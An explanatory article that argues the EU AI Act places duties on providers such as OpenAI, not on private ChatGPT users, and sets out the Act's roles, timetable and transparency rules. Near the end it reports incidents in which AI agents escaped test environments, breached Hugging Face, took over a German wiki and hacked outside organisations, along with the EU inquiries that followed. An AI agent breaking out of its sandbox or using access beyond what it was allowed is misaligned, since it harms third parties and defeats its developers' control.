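# The misconception that the EU AI Act regulates private use of ChatGPT

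## The AI Act and the claim about private users

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act places duties on the companies that build and supply AI and on those who use it professionally. It is therefore a misconception that everyone in the EU who uses ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has legal duties under the Act. A person who uses it for purely private purposes, such as asking for recipes at home, does not have to register or label anything under the Act.

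The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that is to coordinate the Act's supervision in Germany, contain the sentence "The private use of AI systems is not affected by these regulations", with a reference to Article 2(10) of the Act. That is right as an answer to private users who wonder what they have to do. Taken literally, it goes a bit far, because the Act does affect the chatbot they use. The claim that the Act regulates the use of ChatGPT can mean three different things, only one of which is false.

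The claim that private users have legal duties or risk fines under the AI Act is false. The Act calls users with duties "deployers", and Article 3(4) excludes personal non-professional use from the definition. Article 2(10) also exempts people using AI this way from deployers' obligations. Article 99(1), as reworded by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, requires member states to set penalties for infringements "by operators". This term covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, so someone who is none of these cannot commit such an infringement. The way fines are calculated also suggests that they are aimed at companies. According to the Council of the EU's overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, they depend on a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or on a set amount, whichever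 is higher, with more lenient terms for small firms. Other laws, such as those on data protection or defamation, still apply to private users.

It is true, on the other hand, that the Act regulates the product these people use. The exclusion concerns the user's obligations, while the AI system itself stays covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with a personal Christmas card. Someone uses an AI system to put deepfakes on the card, meaning AI-made images that resemble real people and would falsely appear authentic. The company that supplies the system must see to it that those images carry a machine-readable mark. The person who sends the card has no duty to label them. (The guidelines are non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

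The Act does change what private users see. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and not a human, and deepfakes must carry labels, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One wording the Commission suggests for a chatbot's banner is "You are interacting with an AI system". Professional users must label deepfakes, so a private person may see such labels in advertisements without ever having to write one. The machine-readable marks can be metadata or watermarks, which software can detect but a viewer may never notice.

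### Roles in a supply chain

The Act works much like the EU's product-safety laws. Under those laws, a toaster's manufacturer is responsible for its safety, importers and shops have some duties, and the person using it has none. The AI Act applies this scheme to software and borrows much of its vocabulary: companies "place" systems "on the market", high-risk systems go through a "conformity assessment", and authorities carry out "market surveillance". The European Commission says the Act classifies systems by risk according to their intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety legislation. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority. These powers come partly from the EU's general regulation on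 product checks and include withdrawing or recalling an AI system.

Because of this design, it matters who owes each duty in the Act. The amended text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, certain product manufacturers and the authorised representatives of providers from outside the EU. The list ends with "affected persons" located in the Union, whom a quick reader could mistake for another group with duties. The Act also gives people rights, so a private individual can come within its scope without owing anything under it. If a company or authority uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision with legal effects for someone, that person can ask for an explanation. Anyone can also complain to the AI Office about the providers it supervises.

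Two of the roles matter for ChatGPT. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether users have to pay. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, even though it offers a free version and is based in the United States.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. An estate agency whose staff write property listings with ChatGPT is a deployer. The European Commission interprets "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, so the agency doesn't need technical control over how ChatGPT runs. Its employees are not separate deployers, because they act on the agency's instructions. If an employee uses ChatGPT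 at home to help plan a birthday party, neither the employee nor the agency is a deployer, because the use is personal and non-professional.

Even the agency has few duties. It must support the AI literacy of its staff, meaning their ability to use such tools competently and with awareness of the risks. It would also have to disclose the use of AI if it published deepfakes or, in some cases, AI-written text informing the public on matters of public interest. Heavier duties apply to deployers of high-risk systems, and an assistant for writing property listings is not a high-risk system.

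### GPT and ChatGPT

The Act sets separate rules for AI models and the AI systems built around them. GPT is OpenAI's family of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many different products. The Bundesnetzagentur names GPT-4, one of the older models, as an example. ChatGPT is an AI system, the product a person opens and types into. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

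The distinction between an AI system and its underlying model is easy to overlook with ChatGPT because OpenAI provides both. It is clearer when another company builds on the model. If a travel firm uses a GPT model to build a booking assistant and offers it under its own name, the firm is the provider of the assistant and must inform customers that they are dealing with AI. OpenAI remains the provider of the model, with duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The transparency rules in Article 50 apply to systems and do not explicitly cover models, although the European Commission encourages model providers to build suitable measures into their models too.

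Supervision is split in a similar way. According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the prohibitions when one provider supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems and the deployers, so the estate agency would answer to an authority in its own country.

### The four risk classes

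The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk classes, which determine the obligations of providers and deployers. The Act prohibits practices with an unacceptable risk; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, may enter the market only if they meet strict requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. Systems with a transparency risk, such as chatbots and image or text generators, are subject to duties to disclose that AI is being used. The Act adds no obligations for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and video games, which count as minimal risk. This is by far the largest class, estimated at 85 per cent of all AI systems when the Commission prepared its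 proposal.

An ordinary chatbot belongs in the transparency class, where both the European Commission and the Council of the EU put chatbots. The Council uses the older label "limited risk", but both names refer to the same one of the four classes.

A system's class depends on what its provider intends it for, so a tool built on the same GPT model as ChatGPT but sold for screening job applicants would be high-risk, regardless of ChatGPT's own class. A system can also belong to two classes at once, so a chatbot with a high-risk purpose has to meet both sets of rules. General-purpose models fall outside these classes and have their own rules, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models, whose dangers the Act calls "systemic risk".

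### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made by the AI Omnibus. They match the amended Articles 111 and 113 in the Omnibus.

| Date | What began or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's general provisions, including its definitions and the rule on AI literacy, and the first eight prohibitions |
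| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name authorities and adopt laws on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency rules of Article 50; enforcement of those rules, the prohibitions, the AI literacy rule and the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI output |
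| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices |

Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began a year after their duties took effect. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

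The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus delayed the first group by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the technical standards companies need to comply were late and that national authorities were being set up slowly. The Council approved the amendment on 29 June 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started. Guides from before that summer therefore tend to give outdated dates for these rules.

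The transparency rules started on schedule, but providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, as ChatGPT was, got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to build in the machine-readable marks. That same day, the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the ninth prohibition. The lawmakers defined that ban by what providers may supply and what deployers may do. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law, Jarovsky (2026) puts the maximum fines for companies at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban and €15 million or 3 per cent for failing to mark output, whichever is higher in each case.

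No date in the table brings in duties for private users. The definition of a deployer and Article 2(10) are among the Act's general provisions, which have applied since February 2025, so the exclusion was in place before any of the rules on chatbots. The AI Omnibus did not change it. The side-by-side comparison of old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows amendments to paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and a new paragraph 13, but none to paragraph 10. The high-risk rules of 2027 and 2028 will matter to private individuals mostly as job applicants, borrowers or patients, when somebody else uses AI to make a decision about them.

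## How the personal-use exclusion works and where it stops

Two provisions free private users from the duties of deployers. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", unless the system is "used in the course of a personal non-professional activity" (European Union, 2024). Under Article 2(10), the Act does not apply to the "obligations of deployers who are natural persons" (human beings, rather than companies or other legal entities) and who use AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". Recital 13, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the definition and adds that using a system may affect people other than the deployer.

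Article 2(10) exempts people who use ChatGPT privately from the obligations of deployers, but Article 3(4) already excludes them from the definition of a deployer. The exemption is therefore redundant, probably because the provisions come from different drafts, each of which made sense by itself.

### Where the two provisions come from

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded private use in its definition of "user", the term it used for deployers. The wording is otherwise nearly the same as today's and appears in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments from Hungary, Ireland and France.

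The member states took a different route in a compromise text of 19 October 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). A new Article 2(8) exempted people using AI in purely personal non-professional activities from the obligations on users, "except Article 52". Article 52, the forerunner of today's Article 50, contained the transparency duties, including the labelling of deepfakes. Article 2(8) replaced an earlier exemption in Article 29(7).

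The Council of the EU kept the exception for Article 52 in its text of 25 November 2022, which ministers adopted as their negotiating position on 6 December. By then the definition of a user no longer excluded private use, so Article 2(8) was not redundant. It released private individuals from everything except the transparency duties in Article 52. A person who made a deepfake for fun would have had to label it. In a draft of September 2022, the Council had even wanted member states to pay special attention to proportionality when penalising "non-professional users", for example for breaches of Article 52.

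The final Act combines the Commission's exclusion in the definition with the Council's separate paragraph, now Article 2(10), but drops the exception for transparency duties. The exception was removed during negotiations with the European Parliament. The Council of the EU noted in November 2023 that talks on the Act's subject matter and scope had ended without agreement the month before. When the member states approved the outcome, Slovakia asked for the possibility of national rules on AI in non-professional activities, according to the newsletter cur.at. This suggests that at least one government thought the Act left such activities largely unregulated.

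One remaining difference between the provisions is that only Article 2(10) uses the word "purely". In theory, someone whose use is personal but not purely personal could fall outside the Article 2(10) exclusion and still not be a deployer under Article 3(4). The Commission, however, treats the two provisions as one exclusion.

### Personal and non-professional

The European Commission interprets the exclusion as applying only when people act in both a personal and a non-professional capacity. It set out this test in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and repeated it in its Article 50 guidelines of July 2026. An activity is professional if people "gain an economic benefit on a regular basis" from it, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work.

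The word "regular" presumably leaves room for the occasional sale. Someone who has ChatGPT describe an old sofa for a second-hand website earns money once and doesn't become a furniture dealer. The founder of a start-up with no revenue, by contrast, is acting professionally, because the second half of the definition does not depend on income. (Neither example is the Commission's, but both follow from its wording.)

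The European Commission's list of excluded users includes students who have AI write their homework and people who make deepfakes of members of their own household. Its 2025 guidelines give the example of someone who uses facial recognition at home to control access and watch the entrance. That person has no deployer duties, even if they have to pass footage to the police. Another example is an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately. The system remains high-risk and its provider must meet all the requirements, but the person using it has no deployer duties. A doctor or journalist who used facial recognition at work would have to comply with the rules for deployers.

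The "personal" half of the test gets much less explanation. A volunteer who writes a sports club's newsletter with ChatGPT is unpaid and isn't practising a trade, but the newsletter is for the club and is hardly a personal matter. None of these examples settles whether the club is a deployer. The answer would rarely matter much, because a deployer that only uses an ordinary chatbot has few duties.

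### Deepfakes on social media

The meaning of "personal" matters far more when someone posts a deepfake, and the European Commission changed its interpretation within about two months. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* interpreted the term narrowly. Making a deepfake public was not purely personal if it might affect public discourse on matters of public interest, even if no money was involved. In the draft's example, someone who generated a deepfake of their town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it publicly on social media would have had to label it.

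The final version of 20 July no longer includes the mayor or the sentence about public discourse. Instead, the European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals generate "in their personal capacity" and that circulate on social media as an excluded use. Its question-and-answer web page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, has the same example. The Commission gives no reason for the change in the section on personal use.

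The new example doesn't explicitly resolve the mayor case. It assumes that the person acts in a personal capacity, which is what the test is meant to establish, and it doesn't mention political content. An ordinary resident annoyed about a bus lane is probably acting in a personal capacity, while someone posting on behalf of a party probably isn't. Since the Commission deleted the opposite answer, it would be hard to read the final text as still requiring that resident to add a label.

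The draft did have some support in data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts people who process personal data in a "purely personal or household activity", and the EU's Court of Justice has read this phrase narrowly. Its two best-known judgments concern the directive that preceded the GDPR and used the same words. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a catechist in a Swedish parish put information about her colleagues on a home page. The Court held that the exemption covers only private and family life, which does not include publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a camera after attacks on his house, and it also filmed the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The Court again found that the exemption did not apply, because the camera covered public space.

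If the Court carried this reasoning over to the AI Act, a deepfake on an open social media account could hardly be "purely personal". There are good reasons to doubt that it should. The GDPR pairs "personal" with "household", which suggests the home, while the AI Act pairs it with "non-professional", which suggests the absence of a business. A wide exemption also does less damage in the AI Act. The GDPR's household exemption frees the person handling the data from all duties under that law, whereas under the AI Act's exclusion the provider must still mark the image, and the GDPR may still bind the person who posts it. The Commission had also departed from the Court's approach before 2026. Its example of a homeowner using facial recognition at the door closely resembles Mr Ryneš's case, including the footage for the police, yet the homeowner has no duties under the AI Act. The same homeowner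 may well have duties under the GDPR if the camera covers the pavement.

The drafting history also supports the July reading, though less decisively than it first seems. The Council wanted private users to label deepfakes, but the final Act doesn't require it. This shows only that purely personal use is free of transparency duties, not which uses count as purely personal. But a labelling duty makes little sense for deepfakes that nobody else sees. The Council's drafters presumably assumed that showing deepfakes to others could still be a purely personal activity, because otherwise they would not have needed an exception to the personal-use exclusion.

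On balance, the July reading is the better one. Its weak point is that it fits poorly with the purpose of Article 50, which is to protect the public from deception. A convincing fake of a politician can mislead just as many people if a hobbyist made it, and the Court might give that more weight than the Commission now does. Until the Court decides, private users can expect most authorities to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

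### Crimes and prohibited practices

According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exclusion does not cover criminal activities, because they are never purely personal, even if the offender seeks no economic benefit. The Commission leaves the exclusion in place for other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection or consumer law, but notes that those laws still apply.

The draft of May 2026 repeated the point about crime, but the final version omits it. This could mean that the European Commission now prefers to leave such cases to criminal law, especially as the final text adds a sentence preserving other EU and national law. But the Commission also says that its 2025 guidelines already clarify the Act's general exclusions, and refers back to them, so it is safer to assume that the Commission still holds its earlier view.

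That view is open to criticism, first because Article 2(10) doesn't mention crime. Insulting someone is a criminal offence in only some member states, so the same deepfake could make its creator a deployer in one country but not in another. The rule would also do little for labelling, since a fraudster who clones a relative's voice is not going to disclose that it's fake.

The personal-use exclusion could matter for the prohibitions in Article 5, which ban the use of certain AI systems as well as their supply. Several concern workplaces, schools or policing and have little relevance to someone at home. Others cover things a private person could do, such as using AI to deceive somebody into serious harm or to collect faces from the internet for a recognition database.

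The bans in Article 5 probably do not bind people whose use is purely personal. The Act's list of those it applies to includes private individuals only as affected persons. The European Commission also presents the exclusions as relevant to how the bans work in practice, and its guidance on who must respect the bans deals only with providers and deployers. One could argue that the bans still bind private users, because Article 2(10) refers to the "obligations of deployers" and a general prohibition is something else. This is not very convincing, since a ban on using a system is an obligation not to use it. If crimes are never purely personal, however, Article 5 does cover many of the worst private uses.

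The December 2026 ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material applies to deployers as well as providers, so whether a private user counts as a deployer can determine whether he breaks the AI Act. Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of his former partner at home, without earning anything from it. Under the definition alone, he is not a deployer and the ban does not apply to him. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, he would be a deployer if he had committed a crime under national law, and he would then be breaking the AI Act as well. The guidelines are older than the ban, so it is unclear whether the Commission would apply them in this way.

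Whether he is a deployer also decides whether he could be fined, since the penalties under Article 99 are for operators and he is an operator only if he is a deployer. If he is, the fixed maximum amounts in euros would apply to him, because the percentages of turnover are for businesses. These are upper limits, and a fine for an individual would have to be proportionate. The European Commission argues for interpreting the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines, which is a reason not to stretch "deployer" to cover private offenders whom criminal law can deal with.

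### One person, five uses

The exclusion depends on the activity, so it can apply to some of what a person does in a day and not to the rest. A translator in Lisbon, for example, might work for a publisher, accept freelance jobs and build small programs as a hobby.

| What she does | Her position under the AI Act | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a letter to her sister with ChatGPT | Not a deployer, no duties | Article 3(4); the European Commission treats private text generation the same way |
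| Posts a deepfake of the mayor on her own account | No duty to label it | Final guidelines for deepfakes on social media; inference for political content |
| Translates a brochure for a freelance client | Usually a deployer, with few duties | Guidelines on freelance work |
| Translates a novel for her employer | Not a deployer; the publisher is | Guidelines on employees |
| Publishes a chatbot about tram routes | Possibly a provider | Inference from the Act's definitions |

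Small changes in the facts can change some of these answers. Under the Commission's test, if her social media account brings in advertising money every month, posting there is a professional activity and she has to label the deepfake. It isn't clear whether one private joke on such an account would count as professional.

For the brochure, who counts as the deployer depends on who decides how she uses AI. The European Commission regards a company as the deployer if a freelancer operates the system on its behalf and under its control. If the client only orders the work and leaves the choice of tools to her, she is the deployer. When she works for the publisher and follows its instructions, the publisher is the deployer. If the publisher has forbidden ChatGPT and she secretly uses it, the guidelines on employees no longer fit. Her use is still professional, so the exclusion doesn't apply, and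 she may be the deployer herself.

The chatbot is the hardest case because Article 2(10) removes only the obligations of deployers, and the definition of a provider has no exception for hobbyists. But she is a provider only if she places it on the market or puts it into service under her own name. Placing it on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on EU product rules, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists do not normally meet this condition. So a free chatbot without advertising that she put online for fun is probably not on the market in the legal sense.

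Putting into service has no such commercial condition. It means supplying a system "for first use to the deployer or for own use". Private visitors to her website are not deployers, so letting them use the chatbot should not count as putting it into service. But read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot she built for herself, and she would have to mark its output in a machine-readable way even if nobody else saw it. The lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this.

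Her position changes if she gives the chatbot to a hotel for its reception desk. The hotel is a deployer, so she has put the system into service and is its provider, even if she charges nothing. She must design it so that guests know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and so that its output carries machine-readable marks. Releasing the code under an open-source licence would not free her from these Article 50 duties, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover them.

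## What the Act requires of OpenAI

When someone uses ChatGPT privately, the AI Act's duties fall on OpenAI. Suppose a woman in Ghent uses ChatGPT to make a Christmas card. She asks it to write a short verse and to turn a photo of her brother into a realistic picture of him riding a camel past the town hall. OpenAI had to meet most of its duties before she typed anything. Some concern GPT, the underlying general-purpose model, and others concern ChatGPT, the system built on it.

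### Duties for the model

Article 53 sets out the basic duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. OpenAI must write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover how OpenAI trained and tested the model, what the evaluations found and how much energy the model consumes. The AI Office and national authorities can demand this documentation, but private users have no right to read it.

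OpenAI must also give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products. A firm that makes a homework helper out of GPT would struggle to meet its own duties as a provider without knowing what the model can and cannot do. According to OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*, customers can request this documentation through a reporting form. This duty doesn't affect the Christmas card, because OpenAI built ChatGPT itself.

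The third item is a copyright policy. EU law lets companies copy publicly accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has objected. OpenAI's policy must include a way to find and respect these objections.

Finally, OpenAI must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four that the woman can look up, through links on OpenAI's help page. She probably couldn't find out from the summaries whether GPT learned from her old travel blog. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the German copyright group Initiative Urheberrecht called them ineffective without a requirement to name specific datasets or domains, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect*. This criticism was a little harsh, since the template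 does require OpenAI to list large public datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped material.

### Systemic risk

Stricter rules apply to the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 of these operations per second, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

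The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, so the European Commission can update the threshold, designate a model below it as having systemic risk, or accept a provider's argument that a model above it is not among the most advanced. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly belong in the systemic-risk tier. OpenAI has filed an incident report of the kind that Article 55 requires only from providers of such models.

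Article 55 adds four duties. OpenAI must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The risks the European Commission has in mind include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Writing a Christmas verse has little to do with these risks, but the same model may also answer a chemist's questions, so OpenAI has to test it for both uses.

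The reporting duty has proved difficult to apply. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at another company's servers does not obviously fit. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It notified the EU under the Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

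OpenAI filed a report after its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Herbosch is one of the 60 independent experts on the panel that advises the AI Office (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). This uncertainty probably helps OpenAI for now, because it is hard to penalise a company for reporting late when it is unclear whether it had to report at all.

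### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave unclear how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns their duties into detailed commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Where the Act requires reports "without undue delay", the safety and security chapter gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

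Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have accepted as adequate. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign, and the Commission included it in the list of signatories published on 1 August. OpenAI now accepts complaints about its compliance with the copyright chapter through its reporting form. It has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices fit the Code, and it releases "system cards" about the safety of its models. These documents are OpenAI's own account of its practices, and outsiders can't easily check them because the technical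 documentation goes to the authorities and stays confidential.

### The notice on the screen

Article 50 contains the rules for ChatGPT as a system. Article 50(1) requires OpenAI to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. The European Commission expressly counts people who use a system for purely personal activities among those who must be informed, so the woman in Ghent, who has no duties as a deployer, still has a right to this information.

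A regular user may find such a notice silly, and the Act does make an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It accepts, for example, coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. There must be almost no doubt that the system is an AI, and providers have to consider everyone likely to use it, including children and people who know little about AI. OpenAI would therefore be unwise to rely on the exception just because ChatGPT is famous.

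Providers can choose the form of the notice, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the service an "assistant" or saying that it "uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be needed in riskier situations, such as health advice or conversations with someone in emotional distress. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks.

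The duty extends to people other than the user. If the woman lets ChatGPT order prints of her card and it emails the shop by itself, the shop's staff should learn that they are dealing with AI and on whose behalf it is acting. OpenAI has to design the agent to disclose this, and the woman does not have to add it to the email herself.

### The mark in the picture

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. For ChatGPT, the grace period for this duty ended on 2 December 2026.

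The picture of the brother on his camel is a more detailed version of the Commission's Christmas-card example, and it is probably a deepfake. His sister may send the card without a label, but OpenAI must mark the file. OpenAI's duty doesn't depend on whether the picture deceives anyone, so it would also have to mark an obvious cartoon of a camel. Professional users have to label only deepfakes and certain published texts.

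The verse is AI-generated text and in principle needs a mark too. If the woman had written it herself and only asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling, the exception for standard editing would probably apply. The European Commission also excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the marking requirement.

OpenAI's two main marking techniques are attaching a record of origin to the file, under the C2PA industry standard, and hiding a watermark called SynthID in images and audio. Anyone can check a file on a public OpenAI web page. The company's help page describes no comparable watermark for text. That may be a gap, but the Act requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible, and a four-line verse has few places to hide a signal.

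OpenAI concedes that people can sometimes remove these signals and that editing sometimes destroys them. The printed card does not carry the record attached to the file, though the image may still contain the watermark. A relative who receives the card could easily mistake the picture for a real photograph, and neither OpenAI nor the sender would have broken the Act.

### Safeguards against prohibited uses

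The same image generator could produce a sexual picture of a colleague without their consent. The December 2026 ban on AI systems for such material also applies to providers, so OpenAI can't leave compliance to its users. More generally, in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission expects providers of chatbots and similar systems to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate.

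OpenAI says it has technical safeguards and tells customers and users not to use its services for prohibited practices such as social scoring. A technical safeguard, such as ChatGPT refusing to make a picture, applies to deployers and private users alike, whereas a ban on use may not reach private users.

### Supervision, fines and complaints

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It supervises ChatGPT as well as the underlying model, GPT, because OpenAI provides both. This arrangement makes sense because a fault in the product may well come from the model. It is also responsible for AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

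Until August 2026, OpenAI could decide how far to cooperate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had announced that answering information requests and, where necessary, giving access to models would then become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. It covers technical access to models, the appointment of independent experts and the steps that may lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

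OpenAI can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the model rules or Article 50. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, including OpenAI. Large fines may take a while. Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, expects enforcement to build gradually, with companies at first having to show that they are working towards compliance (quoted in Coulter, 2026, *Europe starts enforcing AI Act rules*).

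OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline is of little use for its current products, because GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and its successors came after that.

A private person who thinks ChatGPT breaks the rules can use the AI Office's online Complaint Tool. The European Commission promises to keep the information confidential. The tool is for complaints about AI systems, so a missing AI notice or an unmarked picture would be a suitable subject. The Commission has a separate channel for complaints about the models themselves, but it is meant for companies that build on them. The Act gives individuals a right to complain but creates no claim for damages, so The Star's report that individuals can sue AI providers under the Act is misleading. Someone who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

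### The questions about escaped test agents

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading AI developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv about the requests but did not name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because AI agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerned the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office wanted to know more about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

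On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any finding that OpenAI broke the Act.

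It is unclear whether the Act applies when an agent escapes during development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put such an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports a different view from a Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

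The official's test is sensible as policy but hard to find in the text, since Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market and does not mention effects. According to DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product available in Europe. If OpenAI released it before the breach, the Commission would have a better case, because the exclusion would be much harder to invoke for that model.

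The timing of the breach could also be a problem. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, so it happened before the AI Office could fine anyone, although Article 55 had applied since August 2025. OpenAI could argue that the new powers don't cover earlier breaches, and the Commission could answer that they only enforce duties the company already had. If the Commission imposes a fine, OpenAI can take both questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

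## Where the belief comes from

No one appears to have published a survey of how many people think the AI Act gives private ChatGPT users legal duties, or a fact-check of a viral post making that claim. It is therefore impossible to say how common the belief is or to prove where it started. But the law and much of the writing about it contain wording that could easily mislead a reasonable reader.

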